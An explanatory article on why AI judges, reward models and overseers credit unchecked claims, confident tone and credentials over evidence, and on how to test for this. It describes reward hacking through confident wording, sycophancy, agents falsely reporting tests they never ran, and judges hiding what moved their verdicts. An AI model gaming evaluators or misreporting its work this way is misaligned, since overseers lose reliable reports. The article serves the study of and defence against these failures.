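# Teaching AI Evaluators to Separate Evidence From Unsupported Assertion

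## What is the difference between evidence and assertion?

In AI development, an evaluator is any person or model that scores, ranks or approves an AI system's output. Developers use evaluators to compare systems, to produce scores for training new ones, and to decide whether to accept an AI agent's work. People used to do most of this grading, but language models now do much of it. Both sometimes give credit for claims when they have seen no evidence for them.

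Suppose two answers to a question about the dose of a medicine give the same figure and the same three-line calculation, but one adds, "I am an expert and have checked this." The evaluator cannot see who wrote either answer and has no record of any checking. The longer answer deserves a higher mark only if writers add that sentence more often to right answers than to wrong ones, and the evaluator cannot learn that from the text.

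Evidence is content that the evaluator can check, or content whose presence depends on whether the claim is true. A calculation is evidence, for example, because the evaluator can redo it. An unsupported assertion is a claim that comes with nothing to check. Framing is a broader term for anything in a text that can change while the evidence stays the same, such as tone, stated credentials or claimed source.

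### From preferences to a trained model

Evaluators come in three main kinds. An LLM judge is a large language model prompted or trained to grade another model's output. A tool-using judge can also run code, query data or open files before giving a verdict. A reward model gives each answer a numerical score, which developers use to train another model. An overseer reviews what an agent has done, often by reading its trajectory, the full record of its reasoning text, its actions and their results.

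*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) reprints an influential early prompt for LLM judges from the chat evaluation MT-Bench. The prompt lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail as factors to consider, and warns against favouring an answer because of its position, its length or the assistant's name. It includes no warning about claims the judge cannot check.

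Reward models matter because of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In the standard recipe people see two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. Developers then fit a reward model to those choices with the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r is the score that the reward model gives an answer. If A and B have equal scores, the predicted chance that people prefer A is 50%. If A scores one point higher, it is about 73%. Fitting the model minimises the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), so an answer's truth affects the fit only through the choices people made. Suppose that labellers compare pairs of answers that are identical except that one includes "I have checked this", and they pick that one 60% of the time. The best-fitting reward model will add ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405 points,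 for that sentence, whether or not anyone checked anything.

The last step trains the policy, the model that will talk to users. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser raises the average score minus a penalty. The penalty is β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the model it started as. Lambert derives the exact solution, which multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(score/β) and then rescales. With β at 0.1, if a sentence raises the score by 0.405 points, the odds of it appearing rise about 58-fold. A model that used to add it to 5% of its answers would add it to 75%. Real training runs stop short of the exact optimum, and the β here is illustrative, but a mild preference among the labellers can become a strong tendency in the model.

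This is a case of reward hacking, which means scoring well on the evaluator's measure while doing worse at what it was meant to measure. A typical example, according to Lambert, is a wordy, confident-sounding answer that scores well without being more helpful. Another is sycophancy, which means shifting an answer towards what a user says or seems to want for reasons unrelated to whether the answer is true.

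### How much a signal should move an evaluator

Bayes' rule gives the size of the move. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, a framework for measuring sycophancy, write it out with both of the likelihoods that matter:

P(X | E) = P(E | X) P(X) / [P(E | X) P(X) + P(E | not X) (1 − P(X))]

X is the claim, for example that an answer is right. E is the signal, and P(X) is the evaluator's probability for the claim before the signal arrives. In terms of odds, the new odds are the old odds times the likelihood ratio, P(E | X) / P(E | not X). This ratio is how many times more often the signal appears when the claim is true than when it is false. If the ratio is 1, the evaluator's odds don't change.

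Suppose an evaluator starts out 60% confident that an answer is right, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. The speaker says "certain" in 90% of the cases where they are right and 80% of the cases where they are wrong. Hearing "certain" multiplies the odds by 90/80, or 1.125, which raises them to about 1.69, so the evaluator should end at 63%. Now suppose the answer is a piece of code, and 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones pass a test. Starting from the same 60%, a pass multiplies the odds by 9.5, which raises them to 14.25 and the evaluator's confidence to 93%. A failure would lower its confidence to about 8%.

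"Certain" is much weaker evidence than "it passed the test", even though it sounds stronger, because this speaker says it nearly as often when wrong as when right. If the speaker leaves the word out, the evaluator's confidence in the answer should drop to 43%, since the speaker omits it twice as often with wrong answers (20%) as with right ones (10%). Anyone who wants a good mark therefore has a reason to say "certain" every time.

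Rewarding a model for saying "certain" makes matters worse. For example, a model not yet rewarded for confidence might say "certain" with 20% of its right answers and 5% of its wrong ones. It is then trained as above, with labellers who favour the word by 60 to 40.

| Stage | Says "certain" when right | Says "certain" when wrong | Likelihood ratio | A prior of 60% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 5% | 4.0 | 86% |
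| After training, β = 0.1 | 94% | 75% | 1.24 | 65% |
| After training, weaker penalty (β = 0.05) | 99.9% | 99.4% | 1.005 | 60% |

The model's knowledge is the same in the last row as in the first, but its confident wording now gives almost no information about whether it is right. It has lost calibration, the agreement between the confidence a speaker expresses and how often that speaker is right. People can lose calibration too, without any optimiser, once they learn which words get marks.

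Philosophers of science have long used the ratio this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Inductive Logic* describes it as a pure, objective measure of how strongly evidence supports one hypothesis over another, provided the likelihoods are themselves objective. That condition is hard to meet here, because an evaluator has to estimate the 90% and the 80% from past cases, and the estimates become outdated when further training changes how the speaker talks. The scale is also disputed. Ian Hacking, who put forward the law of likelihood, later noted that a given ratio need not mean the same strength of evidence in every application, a problem that *Measurement of Statistical Evidence* (2022) tries to fix. The dispute probably matters little when an evaluator is comparing two signals about the same answer.

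### Cheap talk and verifiable disclosure

Economists have studied the same problem where the speaker is a seller, manager or adviser. Most of their models are of two kinds, which *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats as the ends of a continuum. In cheap-talk games, the speaker can say anything without a direct penalty. In verifiable-disclosure games, the speaker can withhold information but cannot lie.

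In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much cheap talk can convey when speaker and listener want different things. The speaker ends up reporting, in effect, only which of several ranges the truth lies in. For example, suppose the quality of an answer is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The evaluator wants to give a score equal to the quality, and the speaker wants a score 0.1 higher. Exact reports are useless because the speaker would inflate them, but the speaker can credibly say whether the quality is above or below 0.3. The evaluator then gives the midpoint of the reported range, which is 0.15 for "below" and 0.65 for "above". A speaker whose answer is exactly 0.3 wants a score of 0.4, which is halfway between the two, and so has no preference between the messages. Speakers with worse answers prefer the low score and speakers with better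 answers prefer the high one, so both messages are honest. If the speaker wants a score higher than the quality by 0.25 or more, even a report this coarse is no longer credible.

If speakers want the highest possible score whatever the quality, their words stop meaning anything, because every such speaker would use whatever wording earned more. A policy trained purely to raise an evaluator's score is close to being such a speaker whenever the evaluator cannot check its claims, though the KL penalty and any training that rewards honesty hold it back somewhat. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) rejects both the view that talk that the listener cannot check is never credible and the view that it generally works. Its credibility depends on how far the two sides' interests overlap. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, a speaker can reveal everything it knows when the two sides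 share the same interests, but its talk is no more informative than babbling when their interests are directly opposed.

When a seller can prove a claim, buyers can also learn from silence. Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) make essentially the same argument for this, and Jiang's *Verifiable Disclosure with Strategic Withholding* (2023) illustrates it with numbers. A manager is selling a firm whose value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and can prove the value. If every manager kept quiet, buyers would pay the average, 1/2. Managers with firms worth more than that would therefore show their proof. Silence would then imply a value between 0 and 1/2, so buyers would pay 1/4. Managers with firms worth more than 1/4 would then disclose too, and buyers would pay only 1/8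 for the firms whose managers stayed silent. This continues until only the manager of the worst firm has nothing to gain from disclosing.

In Milgrom's version, a salesman may make vague claims but not false ones. If he says that a product "meets or exceeds" a standard, the buyer assumes that it barely meets it. This follows because the salesman can always disclose everything, so he never makes a report that leaves the buyer with a lower opinion of the product than the full facts would. If some reports left the buyer with a higher opinion, the buyer's opinions would be too high on average, and a buyer who understands the salesman's strategy does not make that mistake. Every report therefore leaves the buyer with the same opinion as the full facts would.

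The result needs strong assumptions. Milgrom's buyer can detect any withholding, which amounts to being able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". Duke University's *Disclosure models* (2025) explains that silence no longer implies the worst if disclosure is costly or the speaker may have had nothing to disclose. In the earlier coding example, suppose every speaker can run the test for free and shows a pass whenever there is one. An answer without a result must have failed, so the evaluator's confidence in the answer should fall from 60% to 8%. If only half of the speakers had access to the test, it should fall to about 45%. For an agent that had the test log at hand but wrote "all tests pass" instead of showing it, the evaluator's confidence should be closer to 8%.

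Even genuine evidence should count for less when the speaker chose which pieces to show. Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few of many facts. The salesman shows the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst fact shown. A judge with a long report and little time to check it is in much the same position.

### Four forms of unsupported assertion

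Four common forms of unsupported assertion in AI output are a confident tone, stated credentials, the AI's reports of its own work, and unchecked citations. Each would need something different to become evidence.

Tone gives an evaluator almost nothing to verify. Boosters such as "certainly" and hedges such as "I think" change how confident a sentence sounds without adding a fact about the subject. An evaluator can only test whether the tone is calibrated, by comparing it with results over many answers.

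A credential is at least a factual claim, and people with real credentials give better answers often enough that it makes sense to ask about them. But anyone can type "as a cardiologist", and the claim is false when a language model makes it about itself. A credential has to be confirmed outside the text, for example in a professional register.

When an agent says "I ran the tests and they all pass", a log may exist that settles the claim. Agents sometimes report work that their trajectories show they did not do, so it is worth asking for the log. Language models are not good at separating evidence from assertion. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) compared two conditions. In one, a lookup tool that the model had called returned a wrong answer. In the other, a user only said that the tool had returned that answer. The user's statement influenced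 most of the models nearly as much as the tool's actual output.

Citations are the most deceptive of the four because each names a document that anyone could open, which makes it look like verifiable disclosure. Inventing a citation is no harder than sounding sure, unless somebody opens the document or the speaker expects that somebody will. A policy whose evaluator never opens sources therefore has little incentive to cite them correctly.

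### Why testimony seldom deserves zero weight

An evaluator should ignore a claim it cannot check only when the claim's likelihood ratio is exactly 1. Suppose a reviewer has been right on 90% of past yes-or-no questions of the same kind, equally often when the answer was yes and when it was no. Their bare "yes" has a ratio of 9 and should raise the evaluator's confidence from 60% to 93%, about as far as the passed test did. The track record supports the "yes", and the evaluator has to be able to see that record, because a speaker's claim to be right 90% of the time is just another assertion.

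Atwell and colleagues argue that a user's opinion is evidence, so a model that moves towards it may be doing nothing wrong. To measure sycophancy, they ask a model for a probability with no opinion in the prompt, then with an unnamed third party's opinion, then with the same opinion presented as the user's own. They attribute the extra movement in the user's case to sycophancy. This seems right so long as the user knows no more than the third party would, but some of the extra movement is justified if the user witnessed the events in question.

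Shapira and colleagues similarly define factual sycophancy as giving a user's assertion more weight than its evidence warrants. They judge the weight by the support available at the time, since good evidence can point to a wrong answer and a baseless claim can turn out to be true. They gave models factual questions with an assertion that contradicted the model's own answer. In half of the cases, the model had been wrong and the assertion was correct. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's position 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When the assertion came from a source that the prompt described as trustworthy, such as an expert, a textbook or a tool result, the rates rose to only 27% for Opus 5 but 98% for Sonnet 5. Opus 5's apparent resistance to sycophancy was therefore partly a general tendency to keep its own answer, even against good evidence.

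These models were answering questions, not grading, so the figures apply to LLM judges only by analogy. Still, sycophancy and responsiveness to credible sources do seem closely linked. Prompts that warned models against sycophancy also made them less responsive to credible sources, and in the frontier models the two drops correlated at 0.87. Shapira and colleagues also zeroed 1,000 weights that supported sycophancy in each of two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The models then gave way to users less often, but they also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources when their first answer had been wrong.

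## How can you test whether a judge follows the evidence or the framing?

Testing a judge takes two experiments. In the first, the experimenter changes the framing but not the evidence, and the verdict should stay the same. In the second, the experimenter changes the evidence but not the framing, and the verdict should change. The first experiment alone would miss a judge that resists unsupported claims but has also stopped responding to good evidence.

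### Changing only the framing

An experimenter can start with the earlier example of an answer about the dose of a medicine. They show a judge the question, the answer and its three-line calculation, ask whether the answer is right, and record the verdict. They then add a cue, such as "I am an expert and have checked this", and ask again in a fresh session so that the first verdict can't affect the second. They repeat this for a few hundred answers, some right and some wrong. The two versions in each matched pair differ only in the cue, so if the verdicts differ by more than chance, the cue is responsible.

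When a judge compares two answers instead of grading one, the experimenter labels both answers, then swaps the labels. The swap doesn't change which answer is better or which comes first, so any difference in quality and any bias towards the first answer cancel out.

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested judges on two paraphrases of the same summary, both written by one model, so that a judge had no good reason to prefer either. The labels credited one paraphrase to a language model and the other to older summarising software. The judges saw the pairs with no labels, with labels, with the labels swapped, and with a credible-looking badge that carried no information. In a final condition, they gave a verdict under swapped labels and were then shown the original ones. Five small open models changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts after seeing the original labels. Being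 asked a second time may itself have suggested that the first verdict was wrong, and the study had no condition in which judges were asked again without new labels.

### Changing only the evidence

In the mirror test, the experimenter keeps the sentence about being an expert and changes the calculation. Deleting the calculation should make the judge less sure of the answer. Altering a number so that the calculation no longer supports the answer should make the judge reject the answer.

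Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, show why the first test is not enough. They gave judges pairs of identical answers, where the correct verdict is a tie, and pairs in which one answer was better. On 102 items, the open model Qwen2.5-32B never preferred one duplicate to the other, whether its prompt was neutral or strict. But it picked the better answer 82% of the time with the neutral prompt and only 59% with the strict one. A judge that called every pair a tie would also score perfectly on the duplicates, but it would never pick the better answer.

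*Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models rely on evidence by removing it. The researchers had models check claims against a document and cite the sentences they relied on, then deleted those sentences and asked again. The right verdict should now usually be "not enough information", so a model that depends on the evidence should abandon its original verdict and lose nearly all of its original accuracy. On claims about Wikipedia articles, four off-the-shelf models lost between 44% and 75% of their original accuracy. A version of Llama-3.1-8B with conventional fine-tuning was right 96% of the time with the full document and lost only 11% of that accuracy after the deletion. Some unchanged verdicts may be justified, because a document can support a claim in more than one place, but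 the fine-tuned model's small loss suggests that it was mostly answering from memory.

Judges vary in how well they follow reversed evidence. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) had judges grade answers to factual questions against a reference answer in the prompt, then replaced the reference with a different one. Answers that matched the new reference should then have passed. On a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8% when the replacement was a random term of the same type, while GPT-5's fell by about two points. The loss nearly disappeared when the new reference agreed with what the judge already believed.

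How much of this is a fault is debatable. The judges were told to grade against the reference, but the new reference was false and often contradicted their prior knowledge. *Judges Follow the Reference* (2026) reports the opposite behaviour in judges that check the values an agent passes to its tools. Changing only the value named in the reference text cut acceptance of correct values by 15 to 57 points on two benchmarks. The results probably differ because models have strong prior knowledge of textbook science and none of a value from one agent's session. A reversal test is therefore easiest to interpret when the judge has no prior knowledge of the answer.

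The result also depends on the kind of change. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, built pairs of clinical notes that differed by a single fact and tested whether judges rated the flawed note below the sound one. Eight judge designs scored 0.79 to 0.94 when the flaw was an added or altered fact, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it was a missing one, where 0.5 is chance. An experimenter who alters evidence but never removes it will overrate judges like these.

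### Controls

Adding a cue also makes the prompt longer and puts new words next to the answer, and either change might affect the verdict. A placebo sentence of the same length controls for both. If the cue is "A specialist in this field has confirmed the answer", the placebo could be "The file that holds this answer uses plain text". The effect of the claim is the difference between the verdicts with the cue and those with the placebo.

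Judges' verdicts also vary when the input stays the same. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four judges ten times on identical inputs with the temperature at zero, a setting that should make a model's output repeatable. The most stable judge changed 0.13% of its verdicts from one run to another, and the least stable changed up to 9.7%. On the close calls where Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdict varied at all, it changed about 40% of the time. Ayyagari recommends at least five runs for each judge. An experimenter can then compare how often the majority verdict changes when the cue is added with how often verdicts change between repeated runs of the same prompt.

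The test should include cues that favour the answer and cues that count against it. A judge that already accepts 95% of answers can accept only a few more, so a favourable cue will seem to have little effect even if an unfavourable one would change many verdicts.

Some of the cues should also be true. If every cue in an experiment is false, a judge that ignores all testimony will score highest. A better design varies how often the cue is right and shows the judge that record. The judge should then follow a reviewer who has been right 90% of the time more often than one who has been right half the time.

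### Counting the verdicts that change

Suppose a judge is right on 160 of 200 items. When the experimenter adds a cue, 24 of the correct verdicts become wrong and 12 of the 40 wrong ones become right. The judge is now right on 148 items, so its accuracy has fallen from 80% to 74%. But the cue changed 36 verdicts, or 18% of the total, so the six-point drop leaves out most of its effect.

Two rates describe this better. The harmful flip rate is the share of correct verdicts that the cue makes wrong, here 24 of 160, or 15%. The helpful flip rate is the share of wrong verdicts that the cue corrects, here 12 of 40, or 30%. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two rates for judges that can run code and inspect files.

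In this example, the cue corrected wrong verdicts at twice the rate at which it made right ones wrong. Accuracy still fell because the judge started with four times as many right verdicts as wrong ones. At the same rates, the cue would raise the accuracy of a judge that started below 67% and lower the accuracy of one that started above it.

A high helpful flip rate doesn't show that the judge can tell good cues from bad ones. Its wrong verdicts are probably concentrated on hard items, where it was unsure and a cue in either direction would change its verdict. Noise also causes flips. If 5% of the judge's correct verdicts turn wrong on a rerun of the same prompt, about 8 of the 24 harmful flips would have happened without the cue. The sample is also small. If harmful and helpful flips were equally likely, 36 flips would split at least as unevenly as 24 to 12 about 7% of the time.

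### Discrimination and leniency

A cue can make a judge worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, or it can make the judge readier to accept anything. The simplest sign of either is a change in the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, separates the two effects. It treats the judge as forming an impression of each answer and accepting those above some threshold. If H is the share of right answers it accepts and F is the false positive rate, then:

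d′ = z(H) − z(F)  and  c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Discrimination, d′, is the distance between the judge's typical impressions of right and wrong answers. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold, and a lower c means a more lenient judge.

Suppose a cue raises a judge's acceptance rate from 80% to 90% for right answers and from 30% to about 47% for wrong ones. The table also includes a case where only the wrong answers carry the cue.

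| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c | Accuracy if half the answers are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | 80% | 30% | 1.37 | −0.16 | 75% |
| Cue on every answer | 90% | 47% | 1.36 | −0.60 | 71.5% |
| Cue on wrong answers only | 80% | 47% | 0.92 | −0.38 | 66.5% |

With the cue on every answer, the false positive rate rises by 17 points but discrimination hardly changes. The cue acts as if it added 0.44 standard deviations to the judge's impression of every answer, right or wrong, much as the reward model in the earlier example added a fixed 0.405 points for "I have checked this". Accuracy falls when half the answers are right, but if 80% were right, it would rise from 78% to about 83%. An experimenter who reported only accuracy could make the same cue look harmful or useful by choosing the test set.

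The last row is closer to the danger in training. If a policy adds the cue mainly when its answer is weak, wrong answers get a bonus that right ones don't, and the judge's discrimination drops from 1.37 to 0.92. A judge that merely becomes more lenient in a laboratory test, where every answer carries the cue, may become much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones when the cue's use depends on answer quality.

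Cues can also make a judge stricter. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five LLM overseers check restaurant recommendations against customer reviews. They varied the account of how the recommending model had supposedly checked its work, and whether each review was labeled with the restaurant it described. Without those labels, accuracy fell from 80% with no account to 70% with the most elaborate one. The overseers still rejected almost every bad recommendation, but the share of good ones they rejected rose from 39% to 60%. Discrimination between good and bad recommendations did not fall, though that estimate rests on a handful of missed errors. The two Claude Opus models shifted much less than the three open models.

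Leniency seems more common where judges grade agents that operate a computer. *OSReward* (2026) found that two-thirds of the judges' errors were incomplete tasks accepted as successes. The remedy depends on whether the problem is the judge's threshold or its discrimination. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) found that Mistral had better discrimination than Llama 3 on trivia questions but a more lenient threshold, so Mistral needs a stricter threshold rather than a more capable replacement. Moving the threshold will not improve poor discrimination. When Fox and colleagues reworded prompts and combined several votes, their judges flagged more or fewer clinical notes but got no better at finding the ones with missing facts.

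### Do a judge's stated reasons reveal what moved it?

Most LLM judges explain their verdicts, and reading the explanations would be much less work than running matched pairs. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) tested whether the explanations can be trusted. The experimenters took 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of plain-language explanations from Reddit, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench, a creative writing benchmark. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the better text in each pair and gave a brief reason. The prompt attributed each text to a human expert, a human, a language model or an unknown source, or dated it to 1950 or 2025. The experimenters then swapped the labels without changing the texts.

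The verdict shift is the change in how often the judge picks the first text when the labels swap. On ELI5, GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when it was labeled 2025 and the other 1950, and 42% of the time with the dates reversed, a shift of 30 points. Gemini's shift was 16 points. For the stories, swapping the dates produced shifts of 16 points for GPT-4o and 4 for Gemini. Flips in opposite directions cancel out, so more verdicts may have changed than these figures show.

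The source labels produced a ranking of expert, human, language model, then unknown, but some parts of it are better supported than others. Labelling a story human instead of machine-written moved GPT-4o by 16 points and Gemini by 22. On ELI5, the same contrast moved GPT-4o by only 4 points, which chance could easily produce with 100 pairs, although the direction was the same for both judges on both datasets. Only GPT-4o judged the expert label, and only on ELI5 against an unknown source. The shift there was 18 points, compared with 7 for human against unknown, so the claim that experts outrank other humans comes from comparing those two shifts, not from directly comparing the labels.

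Neither judge mentioned a label in any of its explanations. Both cited qualities such as clarity and completeness, even where the dates had clearly changed many verdicts.

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, extended the experiment to six judges, all older than today's leading models, and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. Changing which story was labelled as having an educated author moved Qwen3-235B by 74 points, and changing which was labelled as recent moved Claude 3 Haiku by 71. Gender labels have the same form as the others but moved no judge by more than 6 points, so the large shifts can't be due simply to an extra sentence about the author.

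The date or the writer's education could reasonably matter for a factual answer, since an explanation from 1950 may be out of date. They seem less relevant to a short story that the judge has just read, yet the average shift was larger for stories (23 points) than for factual answers (18 points).

Some judges were slightly more open in their explanations this time, mostly on factual questions. On ELI5, Qwen3-235B mentioned the author's education in 76% of its explanations and Gemma-3-27B in 58%, while the other four judges mentioned it in 7% or fewer. On the stories, Qwen's rate fell to 13%, even though education affected its judgments most there. Tapwal and colleagues found that judges rewrote much of their explanation when the labels changed, even if the verdict stayed the same. The researchers did not repeat their runs, so some of the rewriting may be ordinary variation.

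A judge's mention of a label doesn't show that the label affected its verdict. On ELI5, Qwen referred to the author's ethnicity in 46% of its explanations, but swapping the ethnicity labels shifted its verdicts by only 3 points. Gemma referred to ethnicity in 25% of its explanations, and the swap shifted its verdicts by 0 points. An auditor who searched the explanations for signs of bias would have flagged these two judges over ethnicity and missed Claude 3 Haiku's 71-point preference for recent stories, which Haiku never mentioned.

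## Does preference training reward an assertive tone?

Preference training favours answers that sound sure, but mostly by penalising hedges such as "I think". The evidence that it also rewards boosters such as "certainly" is weak, and some of it suggests the opposite. The bias starts with the people who rate answers, seems to grow in the reward models that developers fit to their choices, and also appears in LLM judges.

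### Errors that raters miss

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, measured how tone affects people's ability to notice mistakes. They had five language models write how-to guides, product descriptions and news summaries. In some runs a hidden instruction told the models to sound authoritative, and in others to sound cautious and unsure. Crowdworkers marked the errors in each text. The researchers then checked about 60 texts in each style themselves.

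| Instruction to the model | Texts with a factual error, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the assertive texts, where the researchers found the most. They were paid 60 pence per pair of texts and told to look facts up on Google or Wikipedia, but a confident text probably gave them less reason to check. Tone may not explain the whole pattern. The cautious texts tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong, and the researchers were testing their own hypothesis, which may have biased their error counts.

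Other crowdworkers rated the texts for overall quality, and a third group rated how assertive they were. The two ratings correlated at 0.68. This could mean that raters reward assertiveness, or just that good answers tend to sound sure. Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same level of rated quality. They call this preliminary evidence about RLHF, since the two models differ in many other ways.

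### A penalty for hedges, no bonus for boosters

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, traced the bias from raters to a reward model. They had an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project score 30 common ways of wording replies to questions about capital cities. Plain statements averaged 4.03, boosted ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Boosted replies therefore scored 3.2 points lower than plain ones, and hedged replies 5.9 points lower. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 5.9-point gap means that people are predicted to choose the plain reply over the hedged one 99.7% of the time.

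The people whose choices trained that reward model were much less consistent. Hedges appeared in 4.47% of the texts they chose and 5.02% of those they rejected, while boosters appeared in 2.72% of chosen texts and 2.95% of rejected ones. In head-to-head comparisons, they favoured plain text over boosted text by 9%, plain over hedged by 9%, and boosted over hedged by 8%. The test may explain some of the difference between the raters and the reward model, because Zhou and colleagues describe the replies they scored as opening phrases such as "I think it's", which may not have included an answer to offset the wording.

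In both sources, hedges do worse than plain statements and boosters, but neither source shows boosters doing better than plain statements. A policy can sound sure, and gain the trust that comes with it, just by dropping its hedges. When Zhou and colleagues showed people the opening words of an AI's reply to a hard trivia question, participants relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on boosted ones. When the opening contained a hedge, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time.

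In the earlier example, labellers favoured the word "certain". Suppose instead that they prefer the unhedged version of an answer by 60 to 40, and that before training the model hedges 40% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. With β at 0.1, training to the exact optimum cuts hedging to 1.1% of wrong answers and 0.2% of right ones. A hedge is still a warning, but hedges are now very rare. Before training, a reader who was 60% confident that an answer was right should have become 69% confident on seeing that it was unhedged, whereas after training they should stay at 60%.

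The models that Zhou and colleagues compared fit this pattern. When asked to express their confidence, the base versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2 used more hedges than boosters, and the versions trained with RLHF did the reverse.

### Judges with the answer in front of them

A grader who has the correct answer doesn't need to infer anything from a response's wording. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) used a benchmark called EMBER to test whether LLM judges ignore wording in that situation. A judge sees a question, a reference answer and a response, and decides whether the response is correct. The experimenters added boosters or hedges to each response without changing its factual content. The table shows the share of correct responses, all written by GPT-4, that each judge accepted.

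| Judge | Plain | Boosted | Hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |

Four of the five judges ranked plain responses first and hedged ones last. GPT-4o also became better at rejecting wrong responses when they contained a hedge, with accuracy rising from 82.1% to 88.6%, so part of the change was greater strictness. It also seems to have become worse at telling right responses from wrong ones, since d′, a measure from signal detection theory, fell from 2.37 to 1.84, although that estimate is rough because there were only 156 wrong responses. The size of the effect also depends on the material. On responses from Microsoft's Bing chatbot, GPT-4o dropped only 6.6 points with hedging.

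GPT-4-turbo appears unaffected in the table, but not in a second task, where judges chose between a correct and an incorrect response to an instruction. When the correct response contained a hedge, GPT-4-turbo's accuracy fell from 92.9% to 86.3%, and Llama-3-8B's fell from 77.0% to 46.8%, which is worse than guessing.

One of the stronger hedges began "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", which a strict judge might treat as declining to answer. Human graders didn't, and on a sample of 100 items with reference answers, they were right 87.3% of the time for both plain and boosted responses and 87.0% for hedged ones. Hosking's crowdworkers, who had to look facts up for themselves, were much more easily swayed by tone. The tasks differ, but the comparison suggests that people stop relying on tone once they have the answer, while many LLM judges don't.

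The bias can reverse a comparison between models. With Llama-3-70B as judge, GPT-4o beat GPT-3.5-turbo in 58.6% of comparisons. After the experimenters added hedges to its responses, GPT-4o won only 22.8%.

All of these judges are old by now. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found that bias towards an answer's position had almost disappeared in five LLM judges from 2026. Verbosity still biased all five, and rewriting an answer to change its sentiment could still change their verdicts. Some sentiment rewrites changed nearly every judge's verdict and others changed almost none, so a panel of judges would probably give little protection against this kind of framing.

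### Five reward models and one hedge

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account of how current reward models treat hedging in *One Bias After Another*. They tested three Skywork-Reward-V2 models, one model from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI), and the older OpenAssistant model that Zhou and colleagues had used. One of the Skywork models led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, a standard ranking of reward models.

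The questions came from four sets covering school mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. For each question the researchers took a right and a wrong answer and wrote each in two ways. The direct version began "The answer is", and the hedged version began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". They hold that a reward model able to do the task should score the four versions in this order:

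r(direct right) ≥ r(hedged right) ≥ r(hedged wrong) ≥ r(direct wrong)

The scoring in Zhou and colleagues' trivia game shows why this order makes sense. Players gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and scored nothing if they looked the answer up. People came close to relying on every direct answer and looking up every hedged one. For a player who does exactly that, a direct right answer is worth 1, a hedged answer 0 whether right or wrong, and a direct wrong answer −1.

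The reward models usually preferred a direct wrong answer to a hedged wrong one, which reverses the end of this order. When the right answer was hedged, their accuracy at picking it over a direct wrong answer also fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The table shows both results, averaged over the four question sets, before and after a repair the researchers devised.

| Reward model | Accuracy lost when the right answer has a hedge: before | After repair | Prefers hedged wrong to direct wrong: before | After repair |
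|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 points | 0.8 | 5% | 60% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 points | 1.8 | 13% | 64% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 points | −1.5 | 5% | 60% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 points | 0.5 | 26% | 70% |
| OpenAssistant | 9.4 points | −3.6 | 34% | 46% |

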